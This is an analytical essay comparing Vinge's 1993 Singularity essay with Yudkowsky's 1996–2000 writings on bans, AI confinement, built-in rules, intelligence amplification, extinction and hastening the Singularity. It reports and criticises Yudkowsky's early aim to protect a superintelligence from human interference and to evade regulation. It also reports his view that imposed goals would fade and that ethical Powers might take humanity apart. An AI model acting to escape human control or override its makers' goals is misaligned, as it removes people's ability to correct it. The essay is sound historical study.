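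Yudkowsky may have worried about the Blight without mentioning it in these few texts. The novel also gives readers some excuse for not worrying. Its characters call the Blight a Perversion, which implies that it isn't a normal Power, and most Powers lose interest in lesser beings. A reader could accept Vinge's whole picture and still trust a typical Power.

In a mailing list message of December 2004, Yudkowsky wrote that he had once been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence of SIs" (superintelligences). He gave a more personal explanation for this error in his essay *Beyond the Reach of God*, writing that he had been reluctant to accept that things could really turn out wrong, though he had never stated this feeling as a belief. As far as the texts of 1998 to 2000 show, the feeling had not been shaken by a novel he had already known for years, in which a superintelligence destroys much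 of a galaxy's civilisation.

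## Which of Vinge's outcomes Yudkowsky accepted and which he resisted

In his 1993 essay, Vinge could not keep people and superintelligences apart as he could in his novels, so he asked what people could do about the Singularity. They might ban it, control the machines that bring it about, or improve themselves instead. He then asked what would happen to them if none of this worked. Between 1996 and 2000, Yudkowsky took positions on most of these options, though he seldom presented them as replies to Vinge.

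### Bans

Vinge thought that if the Singularity was technically possible, it would happen, even if every government understood the threat and lived "in deadly fear of it". He reasoned that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that outlaws thinking machines, as the society in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* did, "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

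Vinge's argument works well against a ban in one country. A ban that all governments support would fail only if somebody cheated, and Vinge assumed that somebody would. Yudkowsky made this assumption a rule in *The Plan to Singularity*, a long strategy document he published on 1 January 2000. He advised planners dealing with a large group to assume that at least one member will do the thing they are worried about. He had already reasoned this way in *Singularity Analysis*, where one entry in his list of Zone Barriers imagines all of humanity upgrading itself in step. He expected cheaters to break that arrangement.

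Yudkowsky therefore accepted Vinge's prediction that bans would fail, but he went further and wanted to help them fail. The *Plan* tells supporters to "move against" attempts to regulate AI, and to evade the regulations if they pass. He thought a complete and enforceable ban was unlikely in the United States unless the Singularity became a major public issue. He expected milder measures, such as cuts in government funding or rules on public disclosure, and he considered moving the project to Australia or, if necessary, China. He had also dropped an earlier plan to run the final self-improving program across the internet, mainly because it would have been a tempting target for regulators and protesters.

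Yudkowsky took these precautions, even though Vinge believed that competition reliably defeats bans, because he was worried about a different race. Vinge's competitors all want the same machines, so which of them wins makes little difference to the outcome. The *Plan* describes a race between AI and nanotechnology, and Yudkowsky forecast that nanotechnological weapons would destroy the world if nobody intervened. He would still have considered a ban on AI a disaster if somebody broke it after ten years, because nanotechnology could have arrived first.

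Yudkowsky could imagine one exception to Vinge's argument, a scenario he called "The Pause". In it, one group masters nanotechnology so far ahead of everyone else that it controls the material world. The group confiscates all other advanced technology and declares a thousand-year holiday in which nobody ages or becomes superintelligent. Competition can't defeat this ban because the group has no serious competitors left. Yudkowsky considered the scenario "very slightly plausible", since he didn't think nanotechnology would be easy enough to program for any group to gain so much power alone.

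### Confinement and built-in rules

Vinge aimed his remarks on control at Eric Drexler, the engineer whose *Engines of Creation* (1986) made nanotechnology famous. Drexler agreed that superhuman machines were coming and that they threatened humanity's position, but he thought people could confine them and examine their results safely. Vinge considered confinement impractical for any mind that thinks much faster than its keepers.

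Yudkowsky had little reason to discuss how to confine a superintelligence to protect people, as Drexler and Vinge had, because he didn't want to confine it. The AI in the *Plan* is meant to improve itself until "it can decide what to do next". In August 1999, in *Re: IA vs. AI*, he told the Extropians list that he intended to create a superintelligence "and protect it from interference" by people.

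Drexler also suggested building rules into the machine's mind, like the rule against harming humans that Isaac Asimov gave the robots in his stories. Vinge accepted that such rules might work, but he objected that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so people competing with each other would choose the more dangerous model. His argument depends on how much ability the machine would lose, which he did not estimate. If the loss were small, buyers might happily accept it in exchange for a machine that would never harm them.

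Vinge still called Asimov's idea a wonderful dream. He imagined a willing servant with a thousand times its owner's abilities, which could grant every safe wish and have 99.9 percent of its time left over. The world would fill with benevolent gods, and one of Vinge's own wishes might be to become one of them.

Yudkowsky also expected rules to fail, but for a reason other than competition. In 1998 he thought that a superintelligence would eventually discard any goals people had imposed on it. In *Singularity Analysis* he allowed a small chance that such goals would persist, and called the result "an unimaginative person's childhood fantasy of omnipotence".

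If Vinge was right, safe rules are possible but put those who follow them at too great a disadvantage, though a developer with a long lead over its rivals could perhaps still adopt them. If Yudkowsky was right, no lead would be long enough, and extra time would help little because nobody could use it to make the machine's goals safer. That helps to explain why he was so impatient with proposals for delay. He had to give up this view before he could work on Friendly AI, which depends on people being able to give an AI goals that last.

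### Algernon's Law

The longest part of Vinge's essay is about intelligence amplification. He wanted researchers to see that work on networks and interfaces could be as profound as AI, and he listed projects that a computer science department could start at once. Chess tournaments could admit teams of a human and a computer. Groups could use local networks to work as a "combination organism", separating each person's expertise from their ego. He thought somebody with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. The internet was progressing fastest, and he thought it might cause the Singularity first.

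Yudkowsky's early version of amplification relied on brain surgery. When he announced "Algernon's Law" in November 1996, he promised a step-by-step guide to producing a person with enhanced creative design and causal analysis. The name comes from Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, in which surgery temporarily raises the intelligence of a laboratory mouse and a man.

Two weeks later, Clark (1996) quoted Yudkowsky's original argument to the list in *Algernon's Law ?*. Yudkowsky had argued that if a simple operation could raise intelligence with no downside, it "would have long since occurred as a natural mutation", and that Charlie should have seen the problem coming. Clark disagreed that nature must already have produced all the good ideas, pointing out that it never produced the wheel.

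The law survives Clark's example if one reads it narrowly. A mutation that gives a part of the brain more cells is a small step that evolution could easily have tried many times, whereas wheels on an animal would need many new parts at once. But this reading leaves a lot of room for enhancements that aren't small steps. The surviving text is a revision of February 1999, and in it Yudkowsky (1996), in *Algernon's Law*, lists several ways around his own rule:

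- Engineers can combine changes that are each harmful alone but compensate for one another, which evolution would need eons to assemble.
- They have resources that evolution lacked, such as fast computers and more storage than the genome.
- People can accept a cost that their genes would not, because what is good for the genes isn't always good for the person.

He built his practical proposal on the last of these. A *Specialist* has one mental ability far beyond the normal range because it has taken over brain cells from other abilities. Specialists would have done badly in prehistory, when everyone needed a moderate amount of every ability. Yudkowsky argued that in a modern society, one person with a new ability widens the range of problems humanity can solve, and that a few blind spots are fine if the Specialist is happy.

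The method depends on what he called the Key Hypothesis, that particular emotions evolved to switch on particular abilities. He guessed that despair invokes the analysis of causes, so that people work out why they keep failing, and that frustration invokes the kind of design that combines known parts in new ways. Brain areas that are active during childhood attract more resources, so constant stimulation of the right emotion should make the matching ability grow. In outline, his procedure was:

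1. Record how people talk while they solve problems, and scan their brains, to find a pattern that marks the target ability.
2. Find an emotion that produces the pattern, first by asking people to summon it, then with an electrode.
3. Implant stimulators in chimpanzees for a year, and go no further if they die of unknown causes.
4. Implant them in children, with informed consent that does not come from their parents.

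Yudkowsky didn't test any of this. He described his pairings of emotions and abilities as tentative, and supported them with evolutionary explanations that he called rationalisations. He admitted that nobody could predict which abilities a child would lose. Part of his confidence seems to have come from his view of himself. In August 1999, in *Re: Neurohacking*, he wrote that a true Specialist has to begin as a child and that he had been "showing signs" by the age of three. One person's account of his own mind can't show that stimulating an emotion would produce someone like him.

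Algernon's Law also has very little to do with the kind of amplification that interested Vinge, because it applies to brain tissue. A mutation could not have given anyone a workstation or an internet connection, so their absence from nature is no evidence of a hidden drawback. Yudkowsky could not use the law to argue against Vinge's networks and interfaces, and needed other reasons when he turned to AI.

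### When and why he put AI first

In the surviving text of "Algernon's Law", Yudkowsky calls the Singularity "dependent upon" neurohackers, his word for people who alter the brain's hardware. This passage probably dates from 1996, since it fits his doubts that December about whether an unenhanced human could design an AI and conflicts with what he was saying well before the revision. In September 1998 he wrote in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, "In real life, I expect the Singularity to occur due to AI." He added that a few Specialists might help write the program, "but we will not actually be the Singularity". He therefore changed his mind between December 1996 and September 1998.

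Yudkowsky still believed that amplification works. *Singularity Analysis*, from the same month, says that human intelligence "isn't all that hard to enhance". He objected that amplification is slow, because it is a two-stage cycle in which technology improves people and the improved people then improve the technology. Each cycle has to wait for the people, whereas an AI that rewrites its own code needs only one stage.

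The wait is long because the enhancement has to start in infancy. In the August 1999 message, Yudkowsky doubted that Specialists could help before the age of about 11, and put their greatest productivity between 15 and 17. An infant enhanced in 2000 would therefore have begun to contribute around 2011 and reached full strength around 2016. Vinge had estimated that a link through the optic nerve could carry about a million bits a second, but only if engineers placed an enormous web of electrodes with great precision. He thought it might be more promising to have the connections in place while an embryo's brain was still forming, and suggested experiments on animals. In humans, that approach would have involved a similar delay, because the children would have had to grow up first.

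Vinge's networks and workstations don't have this problem because adults can use them immediately. Yudkowsky rejected them for a different reason. In another September 1998 exchange, somebody asked why an enhancer would need to untangle the whole evolved mind and not just its interfaces. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* that the aim was basic improvement, "not just surface links to pocket calculators". Vinge wanted to build on what evolution had already solved, but Yudkowsky thought the evolved solution was too tangled to build on.

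Vinge and Yudkowsky both used the example of a human chess player combined with a chess program. Vinge wanted the two to play as a team, to find out what the human could do with the machine's help. Yudkowsky imagined joining Garry Kasparov and Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, into one mind, to show what an AI would have if it reached human ability. Such a mind could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square and "blink out for a fraction of a second" while a million moves went by. He thought a machine would combine human judgement with fast search automatically, since both would be parts of one program. This is a reasonable argument that human-level AI would quickly become more than human, but it doesn't refute Vinge's point that a good interface is easier to reach than human-level AI.

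The *Plan* compares the technologies by when Yudkowsky estimated each would arrive at the current rate of progress, if none of the others came first and sped it up.

| Technology | Yudkowsky's estimate |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2010 or earlier |
| Adults with brains altered for greater rationality | 2015 |
| AI | 2020 |
| "Vingean headbands" that link mind and computer | 2020 |
| People enhanced as children begin to contribute | 2030 |
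| Uploading, or moving a human mind onto a computer | 2040 |

These dates don't favour AI by themselves. Yudkowsky expected the headbands in the same year as AI and rationality-enhanced adults five years sooner. If nanotechnology led to a war that ended everything, all the others would arrive too late. He decided by how far extra money and effort could bring each date forward. He thought AI was easy to invest in and fairly easy to accelerate, so a determined project might finish between 2005 and 2010. He put uploading thirty years behind nanotechnology and thought it would be much harder to speed up. He doesn't make the same comparison for the headbands, though they had the same date as AI. The contents list he posted with the *Plan* does include a short section called "IA and AI", which uses Vinge's abbreviation.

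The risk of war also made Yudkowsky largely indifferent to which kind of mind came first. In March 1999, in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, he replied to an opponent who wanted to become superintelligent himself before anyone built an AI. Yudkowsky argued that AI would be possible far earlier, that delay greatly increased the probability of a "killing war", and that the opponent, once upgraded, might be unrecognisable as a former human. He concluded that people had a better chance of getting what they wanted from AI, "almost regardless of the relative probability of AI hostility and AI benevolence".

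Invented numbers can illustrate how much that claim requires. Suppose AI has a 70 percent chance of arriving before a war, while somebody who waits to be uploaded has a 20 percent chance of living that long, and then a 90 percent chance of still caring about the same things. Waiting succeeds 18 percent of the time. Building AI does better if the AI is friendly in more than about 26 percent of cases, since 0.7 × 0.26 is roughly 0.18. So building AI can be the better choice even if the AI is considerably more likely to be hostile than friendly, but not if friendliness is very unlikely. The comparison leaves out a third choice, delaying for a few years to improve the odds of friendliness. That choice looked worthless to Yudkowsky as long as he believed that nobody could fix a superintelligence's goals.

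His opponent drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. He wrote in *a reply in the same thread* that any Power other than oneself is completely unpredictable and leaves everyone else at its mercy. He concluded that a rational person should delay the Singularity "at (almost?) any cost" until he can transcend himself, and should move into space to survive the wars in the meantime. This advice works for at most one person, because everyone else would still be at the mercy of somebody else's Power.

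The argument continued that summer in a thread called "IA vs. AI". Yudkowsky told a member called den Otter that the first people to upload would be closer to "suicide volunteers", and that if those first uploaders were charitable, it would be much safer to go in the second wave. Den Otter expected researchers to start with animals and then use people who didn't understand what uploading could give them. In *Re: IA vs. AI* Yudkowsky replied that the only way to do that would be to grab "random derelicts off the street".

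The *Plan* kept amplification as a fallback. If nanotechnology came first, Yudkowsky's best hope was a crude AI that made up for poor design with enormously fast hardware. If that failed, he would try "emergency neurotranscendence", which meant attaching microscopic devices to brain cells to make somebody clever enough to write the AI or save humanity some other way. He saw that such devices would probably arrive after nanotechnological weapons, so people would have to prepare the designs in advance or cut corners on safety. By 26 February 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) was telling the list in *Neurohacking* that neurohacking was not significant on the scale of superintelligence.

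### Minds without "fang and talon"

Vinge had hoped to find that amplification was clearly safer than AI, but he admitted that he hadn't. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge thought that millions of years of evolution had taught humans to see competition as deadly, although in the modern world the losers usually copy the winners or go to work for them. An amplified human might keep the old attitude and gain much more power to act on it. A creature built from scratch might be more benign than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon".

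Yudkowsky later said something similar. In the *Plan* he urged supporters to make people feel "the holiness of creating a new mind unmarred by hate", and in *Creating Friendly AI* he argued that selfishness and aggression are products of evolution that an AI wouldn't develop by itself. He almost certainly knew Vinge's essay by then, so he could have taken the idea from it.

The documents support only a resemblance. Yudkowsky had been reasoning about how evolution shaped the brain since at least 1996, and Algernon's Law depends on that reasoning. In *Singularity Analysis* he explained the split between emotion and reason by saying that the two systems evolved under different pressures, and asked what sort of sadist would build the same split into an AI. Someone who reasons this way can infer without help that a designed mind needn't have hatred, because hatred evolved.

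Yudkowsky also failed to use Vinge's point where it would have helped him most, against people who wanted the first superintelligence to be an uploaded human because they expected it to be nicer. An uploaded human would bring the fang and talon along. Yudkowsky wrote in the *Plan* that he doubted whether it mattered if a mature mind had started out as "a baby human or a baby AI". Even if human minds were nicer, which he granted for the sake of argument, he thought sabotaging AI projects would be a mistake because infighting would make both kinds of Singularity less likely and war more likely. In the March 1999 dispute, his opponent quotes lines, almost certainly Yudkowsky's, which claim only that AI Powers are not certain to be less friendly than human ones. He favored AI over uploading because he thought it would be quicker.

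### Three questions about human survival

Vinge listed the physical extinction of humanity as one possible result of the Singularity, but thought that it "may not be the scariest". He illustrated a worse one by analogy with how people treat animals. A world of superhuman minds would still have uses for automation at about the human level, such as running devices or handling routine work inside a larger mind. Some of these components might only process signals and be more like whales than people. Others might be very human, except for a single-minded dedication that "would put them in a mental hospital in our era". These components might be the closest thing to humans left.

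Yudkowsky's most systematic treatment of humanity's fate builds on his three questions in *Singularity Analysis* about whether superintelligences need efficiency, whether they value humans, and whether they would upgrade humans by force. The third question only arises if they value humans, so there are six combinations. Yudkowsky gave the outcomes as short rules, which the table applies to each combination. "Upgrade" means that humans become superintelligences.

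| Need efficiency? | Value humans? | Upgrade by force? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | – | Everyone dies |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Upgrade, unless it is more efficient to keep people human |
| Yes | Yes | No | Upgrade or stay human forever, whichever is more efficient |
| No | Yes | Yes | Upgrade |
| No | Yes | No | People live on as software until they "grow up" |
| No | No | – | People probably get all the computing capacity they want, or are left alone with their atoms |

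Yudkowsky's rules overlap in the two cases where superintelligences need efficiency and value humans. Under one rule, the choice depends on the need for efficiency, while under two others it depends on the answer to the question about force. Where they conflict, the table uses the efficiency rule, because a superintelligence that is short of matter would presumably have to consider how much matter each option requires.

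Human death appears in only one row, but that doesn't show how probable it is. If the first two questions were independent coin tosses, the chance of death would be one in four. Yudkowsky offered no such estimate. He admitted that when he used to say the Powers would be ethical, he hadn't realised that "the ultimate good could mean rendering down all of humanity for spare atoms". So his superintelligence might kill everyone because it was ethical, a possibility that Vinge didn't raise.

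For the cases where superintelligences value people but also need efficiency, Yudkowsky added in brackets that perhaps only the valuable *part* of a person would remain. That is the closest he came to Vinge's fear of humans surviving as fragments. He asked first about humans as a supply of atoms and then about whether they matter, but he had no row for superintelligences that keep people because they are useful, as Vinge's working components are.

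He may have thought such work wouldn't exist. Elsewhere in *Singularity Analysis* he says that superintelligences can hand boring tasks to "algorithmic subprocesses", and someone who wants to process a signal has no reason to use anything as wasteful as a person. This is a fairly good answer to Vinge, though Yudkowsky didn't offer it as one. Vinge could reply that some tasks need a mind with general intelligence, and that the most efficient design for one might be a lot like a human.

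Vinge's dedicated creatures also look much like Yudkowsky's Specialists, who have one enormous ability and lack several others. Yudkowsky had proposed Specialists in 1996 as a way to help humanity, while Vinge listed his creatures among the worst outcomes. They differ mostly in who benefits. Vinge's creatures exist for the larger mind that uses them, whereas Specialists remain people with their own lives, and Yudkowsky made their happiness a condition.

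By the time of the *Plan*, Yudkowsky associated extinction mainly with nanotechnology. He defined failure as any event that sterilises the Earth and destroys all intelligent life in the Solar System, and success as the existence of at least one superhuman mind powerful enough to prevent this. Vinge had treated the Singularity as the danger and asked how people might survive it, whereas the *Plan* presents it as the means of survival. Yudkowsky never withdrew the first row of his table, but it no longer had much effect on his strategy, because he expected people to die anyway if they delayed the Singularity.

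### Good's rule

Vinge responded to these dangers with an idea he attributed to I. J. Good, though he couldn't find where Good had published it. He paraphrased this "Meta-Golden Rule" as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge found it wonderful and paradoxical, and said most of his friends didn't believe it because the payoff was so hard to state.

The difficulty with this rule is that favours only go downwards. If humans are kind to chimpanzees, the chimpanzees can't repay them, and a superintelligence gains nothing by rewarding humans for it. Vinge's defence was that if people managed to follow the rule, it "might say something about the plausibility of such kindness in this universe". Human kindness would then be evidence that at least one intelligent species treats weaker creatures well without being forced to, so others might too. This evidence is rather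 weak because it comes from a single species with a mixed record towards animals.

Yudkowsky and Vinge both hoped that superior minds would treat humans decently, and Yudkowsky's Mortal/Singularity Compact supplies the missing payoff. A superintelligence that keeps the Compact treats its makers well to encourage Singularities elsewhere, so good treatment doesn't depend on its kindness. The last row of his table relies on the same motive. There, superintelligences that don't value humans still give them capacity because it "encourages Singularities". He didn't mention Good's rule when he described the Compact.

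### Humans as their own successors

Vinge also asked what people should want if they could shape the Singularity exactly as they liked. He answered that "humans themselves would become their own successors". These successors would remember where they came from, which would soften any injustice they did. People who preferred to remain as they were could expect kind treatment, perhaps even the illusion of being masters of godlike slaves. Everyone could live as long as the universe lasted.

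Even this left Vinge uneasy. He argued that a mind that never grows can't live forever in any worthwhile sense, because after a few thousand years it would be "more like a repeating tape loop than a person". So it has to grow, and he wondered what fellow-feeling it could have, once it had grown enough, with the soul it used to be.

*Singularity Analysis* describes an outcome called "The Archive" that appears to avoid the choice between upgrading people and preserving their old personalities. People are upgraded until nothing remains of the old personality, but superintelligences with unlimited memory keep the earlier versions running as active programs. Millions of altered versions might try strange experiments, while the person who first saw the new age would always exist as a backup. Yudkowsky thought this was probably "the most fun place to be from a human's perspective", though he rated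 it "low probability".

Vinge's tape-loop argument is a problem for the Archive. A backed-up mind either stays at its original capacity and eventually repeats itself, or grows and stops being a backup. Yudkowsky partly allowed for this, since he expected an archived mind to drift at the highest level of intelligence it could reach without losing its identity. But if its capacity is fixed, even a larger mind will eventually run out of new thoughts, though it will take longer.

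Yudkowsky was less troubled than Vinge by the loss of the old self, because he thought only fear of change made people cling to it. He also didn't share Vinge's preference for human successors. In July 1999 somebody on the list complained that many AI researchers did not have humanity's best interests in mind. Yudkowsky replied by asking to be included among them, because he had openly declared that his first allegiance was not to humanity. The next month he added that he had no allegiance to AIs either, and would move against them if he thought they would cause harm.

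Yudkowsky accepted that human succession might happen after the Singularity, and it follows from several rows of his table, but he refused to make it a condition. Vinge wanted the first superhuman beings to have been human, so that they would remember their roots. In Yudkowsky's plan, the first one is a machine, and humans join it later if it values them enough to let them.

| Option | Vinge in 1993 | Yudkowsky | Verdict |
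|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Competition defeats bans | Agrees, and plans to resist or evade regulation (2000) | Accepted |
| Confinement | Impractical | Wants to protect the machine from interference (1999) | Not addressed |
| Built-in rules | Safe rules lose to unrestricted rivals | Imposed goals don't last (1998) | Changed |
| Amplification | Probably easier than AI | Comes first (1996), then too slow (from 1998) | Accepted, then rejected |
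| Extinction | Possible, but perhaps not the worst outcome | Follows if superintelligences need atoms and don't value people (1998) | Accepted |
| Survival as components | Possibly worse than extinction | Has no place among his outcomes (1998) | Not addressed |
| Benign treatment | A hope with no clear payoff | A trade between superintelligences and their makers, "low probability" (1998) | Changed |
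| Humans as successors | The best that people can ask for | Possible, but not worth waiting for (1999–2000) | Changed |

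## The duty to hasten an unknowable future

In the abstract of his 1993 essay, which also circulates as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge asked whether people could avoid the Singularity and, if not, whether they could guide events so as to survive. The options he weighed there did not include a duty to bring it about. He was asking how to protect humanity, and people can guide events only if their choices before the Singularity affect what happens after it.

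Yudkowsky began with the same claim about unpredictability and ended by urging people to hasten the Singularity. When he announced "Staring into the Singularity" in 1996, he called discussion of life after the Singularity futile, and in the next sentence he gave the essay's Interim Meaning of Life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He was still in a hurry two years later, when he wrote in his comment for Hanson's collection that his T-shirts had "Singularity 2005" on them and that this was a target date, not a prediction.

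Yudkowsky had an argument connecting the two sentences in the announcement, which depends on knowing that the future would be good while knowing almost nothing else about it. Without that argument, the sentences look inconsistent, because people normally have no reason to hasten a future they can say nothing about.

### A goal for the meantime

An interim goal, in Yudkowsky's sense, is one that somebody acts on while the true purpose of life, if there is one, is unknown. The 1996 announcement gives only his conclusion. He published pieces of the reasoning in 1998, and years later he set out the whole of it in an essay called *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. There he attributes the argument to "Eliezer1997" and warns that he doesn't trust his own reassembly of it. It agrees well with what he wrote in 1998, so the outline is probably right:

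1. Nobody knows whether anything has value.
2. If nothing has value, no choice is better than any other. That case gives no reason for or against doing anything, so people can ignore it.
3. If something does have value, people should find out what it is and act on it.
4. Philosophers have failed to settle the question in 2,500 years, so it is probably too hard for humans.
5. A superintelligence would be better at working out the ultimate good, more likely to be moved by it and better equipped to bring it about.
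6. People should therefore create a superintelligence as soon as they can.

Yudkowsky had other reasons besides the slow progress of philosophy for thinking the question too hard. He grouped it with two others, how consciousness arises and why anything exists at all. He suspected that the three were linked, because the felt quality of pleasure seemed to be one of the best candidates for something desirable in itself. He also guessed that the solution involved physics that the human brain uses but can't understand. In *Singularity Analysis*, he again named pleasure as the most plausible candidate for an objective goal, though he said he had no idea what the real one was.

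Yudkowsky wanted AIs to reason this way too. An AI would act on interim goals until some unknown point, when it would know a goal with real value and act on that. If it became certain that every goal had zero value, its goal system would collapse and it would stop acting. Yudkowsky gave this a "moderate probability" and said he wouldn't worry about it while the probability was below 100 percent. He called the human version of the system Externalism.

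In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, Yudkowsky (1999) gave people a role as well as a task: "Our role in the cosmos is to become or create our successors."

### Why the size of the chance drops out

The second step is easier to assess as a comparison of expected values. Let *p* be the probability that something has value. Suppose that, if it does, hastening the Singularity leads to a future worth *H* and delaying it leads to one worth *D*. If nothing has value, both futures are worth zero. The advantage of hastening is then

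*p* × (*H* − *D*) + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p* × (*H* − *D*).

With invented values of 100 for *H* and 60 for *D*, the comparison looks like this:

| Probability that something has value | Expected value of hastening | Expected value of delaying |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 30 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.6 |

Someone who is 99 percent sure that life is meaningless should hasten the Singularity, just like someone who thinks the chance is even. The probability changes how much better it is to hasten the Singularity, but hastening it is still the better option unless *p*, the probability that life has meaning, is exactly zero. This explains a remark Yudkowsky made to the Extropians list on 7 September 1998, which otherwise sounds reckless. He said his dedication was "fairly unaffected" by whether the probabilities of the dark possibilities, including that life is meaningless, were 0 percent, 90 percent or anything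 in between.

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky objects that the cancellation works equally well if every outcome is worth 100, because a world where everything is equally wonderful gives no more guidance than one where everything is worthless. He concludes that he had been treating utility as a substance the world contains more or less of, when only the differences between outcomes matter to a choice. That is a fair criticism of how he thought about value, but the arithmetic still holds, since cases where all outcomes have equal value still don't affect the choice.

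The arithmetic can't show that *H* is greater than *D*, which has to be assumed. If the two numbers in the example change places, the same cancellation shows that people should delay the Singularity, however unlikely it is that anything has value. So the preference for haste comes entirely from the claim that a superintelligence would find the good and pursue it, not from ignoring the meaningless case.

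The comparison also omits a third option, which is to spend a few more years trying to make the superintelligence turn out well. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rushed project has a 50 percent chance of a good result, that a careful one takes three years longer, and that each year carries a 2 percent risk of a war that ends everything. Civilisation would have about a 94 percent chance of surviving the wait, so the careful project would be better if it then had more than about a 53 percent chance of a good result. If the risk were 30 percent a year, civilisation would survive the wait only about a third of the time, and rushing would be better even if care guaranteed a good result.

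Yudkowsky feared a war fought with nanotechnology, and the possibility of one makes waiting riskier. His more basic reason for leaving out the third option was that he believed nothing people did to an AI's goals would last. If so, taking care would not improve the chance of a good result, and any delay would be a pure loss.

### If morality is only what people want

The six steps also omit the possibility, which Yudkowsky raised in his comment for Hanson, that morality is arbitrary. It might differ between observers and come from evolution instead of logic, so that what people happen to want is all the value there is. In that case, he admitted, "I could be suicidally wrong", though he added that immortality and godhood might be worth the risk.

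This possibility doesn't cancel. If people's own desires are what matters, a superintelligence that takes them apart for raw material does something terrible, and its superior reasoning is no excuse. Suppose hastening is better than delay by 40 if there is an objective good, and worse by 100 if there are only human desires. Give the objective good a probability of 50 percent. If the chance that only desires matter is 10 percent, hastening comes out ahead by 10. If that chance is 30 percent, it comes out behind by 10. The size of the chance now decides the matter. (The sum also puts two theories of value on one scale, which some philosophers would dispute.)

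Yudkowsky dealt with this by ranking rational goals, "even hypothetical rational goals", above arbitrary ones in his decision procedure. That removes the difficulty, because any chance of an objective good, however small, then outweighs everything people care about. The argument resembles Pascal's wager, in which a small chance of God outweighs all worldly interests. But the ranking is a rule he adopted, and it doesn't follow from the cancellation of the meaningless case. He gave no reason to accept it to anyone who doesn't already share his preference for objective goals.

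Yudkowsky used a similar shortcut against people who feared for humanity. As he later reconstructed it, anyone who says that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity must mean either that this is the right thing to do or that nothing is right. They shouldn't object if it is right, and they have no grounds for objecting to anything if nothing is. This leaves out the possibility that a superintelligence does the wrong thing because it is mistaken about what is right or doesn't care.

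### How arbitrary goals were supposed to fade

Yudkowsky relied on two claims to rule out a superintelligence that does wrong. The first was that "questions of morality are questions of truth". He expected a superintelligence to get good and evil right even if its makers had taught it wrongly, just as it would with arithmetic. The second was that goals without rational support, which he called arbitrary, give way to rational ones as intelligence grows. He classed as arbitrary human emotions, oaths, and any purpose that programmers impose.

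*Singularity Analysis* gives three reasons for this. Rational goals have deeper justification, so they agree better with everything else the mind believes. They are also more stable when the mind redesigns itself. Finally, doubts about an arbitrary goal reinforce one another, and nothing restores the goal once it is gone. Yudkowsky compared such a goal to circular reasoning, which can keep itself going but can't restart once it stops.

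According to the third reason, an AI that rewrites itself can lose any of its goals but can work out again only the rational ones. Even a small chance of loss could add up. In a simple model where an AI has a 1 percent chance of losing an arbitrary goal at each rewrite, the goal survives a hundred rewrites about 37 percent of the time and five hundred rewrites less than 1 percent of the time.

The model's weak point is its assumption that the rate of loss is constant. An AI with a goal has a reason to check before each rewrite that the new version will keep the goal, since a version without it won't bring it about. The AI can also get better at checking as it becomes more intelligent. If it reduces the chance of losing the goal to one in a million per rewrite, the goal survives five hundred rewrites 99.95 percent of the time. Intelligence could therefore preserve an arbitrary goal as easily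 as eliminate it, even if the goal isn't rational.

Yudkowsky also argued from history that slightly more intelligent humans had long been replacing evolution's goals with their own. He was scathing about people who expected to go on enjoying chocolate after the Singularity, calling them "futurian chocolateers". He said they were claiming that an unstable, inconsistent set of desires would beat a superintelligence's goals at every stage of its growth. He may have been right about humans who rebuild their own minds, because evolution gave people conflicting desires, and anyone who thinks hard has to give some of them up. A designed mind might not have this problem, because it could have only one goal.

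Yudkowsky gave an 85 percent chance that there is an exact cutoff beyond which rational goals are *certain* to win. He restricted this estimate to seed AIs, programs built to improve their own design, that humans could design. Separately, he thought it "near-certain" that rational goals would win even if losing remained possible. His probability that a superintelligence would be moral was therefore higher than 85 percent. The 85 percent figure is also unrelated to whether humans would survive. He gave no calculation for either estimate.

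Even if arbitrary goals fade, something has to replace them. Yudkowsky thought that an AI with no goals could reason its way to one. The LessWrong post *Real meaning of life has been found*, whose author still accepts the argument, quotes the passage of the *Frequently Asked Questions* where Yudkowsky says plainly that it could. A reader replied by asking why an AI without goals would carry out that reasoning at all. If it does have some small goal, such as finishing the reasoning, it could learn that another goal is better and still not adopt it.

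This is a version of the old objection that statements about what ought to be can follow only from other such statements. The young Yudkowsky answered that, by the same reasoning, a cause can come only from another cause and a real thing only from another real thing, which would prove that nothing exists. Since things do exist, he thought that arguments of this form must go wrong somewhere. But even if the argument about existence does go wrong, that doesn't show where an "ought" comes from, or that a machine would obey one. He later wrote that he had imagined "should" as an essence that compels any mind that derives it, and had assumed that this was what people mean by "right".

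### Ethical Powers and spare atoms

Before 1998 Yudkowsky had concluded from this theory that ethical Powers would let him survive and become one of them. He recalled in the post of 7 September that he had spent much of his time telling people to concentrate on reaching the Singularity instead of describing the utopia beyond it, which fits the 1996 announcement. He privately expected to enjoy that future, which probably made it much easier for him to call discussion of it futile.

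By September 1998 Yudkowsky was still sure that the Powers would be ethical, but no longer sure that this ruled out "taking us apart for spare atoms". In *Singularity Analysis* he explained that he hadn't realised how little idea he had of what "ethical" meant. Before the debate on the list opened, he had already written in his comment for Hanson that he didn't know whether Singularities upgrade mortal races or disassemble them.

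Yudkowsky presented the change as intellectual discipline. He wrote in the post that a good philosophy contradicts its owner, and his earlier one had matched his wishes suspiciously well. He was now willing to accept that his only reward would be a painful death for himself, for those he loved and for the entire human race. There is something admirable in how he noticed that his conclusion matched his hopes and tried to find out how they had influenced his reasoning. But a conclusion isn't more likely to be true because it is unwelcome, and he questioned only the part of the theory that favoured him, not whether the Powers would be ethical at all.

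The change also made the central claim very hard to test. As long as "ethical" implied that people survive, the death of humanity would have refuted the claim. Afterwards it was compatible with any outcome, because whatever happened would count as good. In the comment for Hanson he wrote that if the Powers exterminate someone, they will have reasons so compelling that the victim, once upgraded, would "helpfully commit suicide". He also held that if the Singularity is evil, the Powers will work that out and stop.

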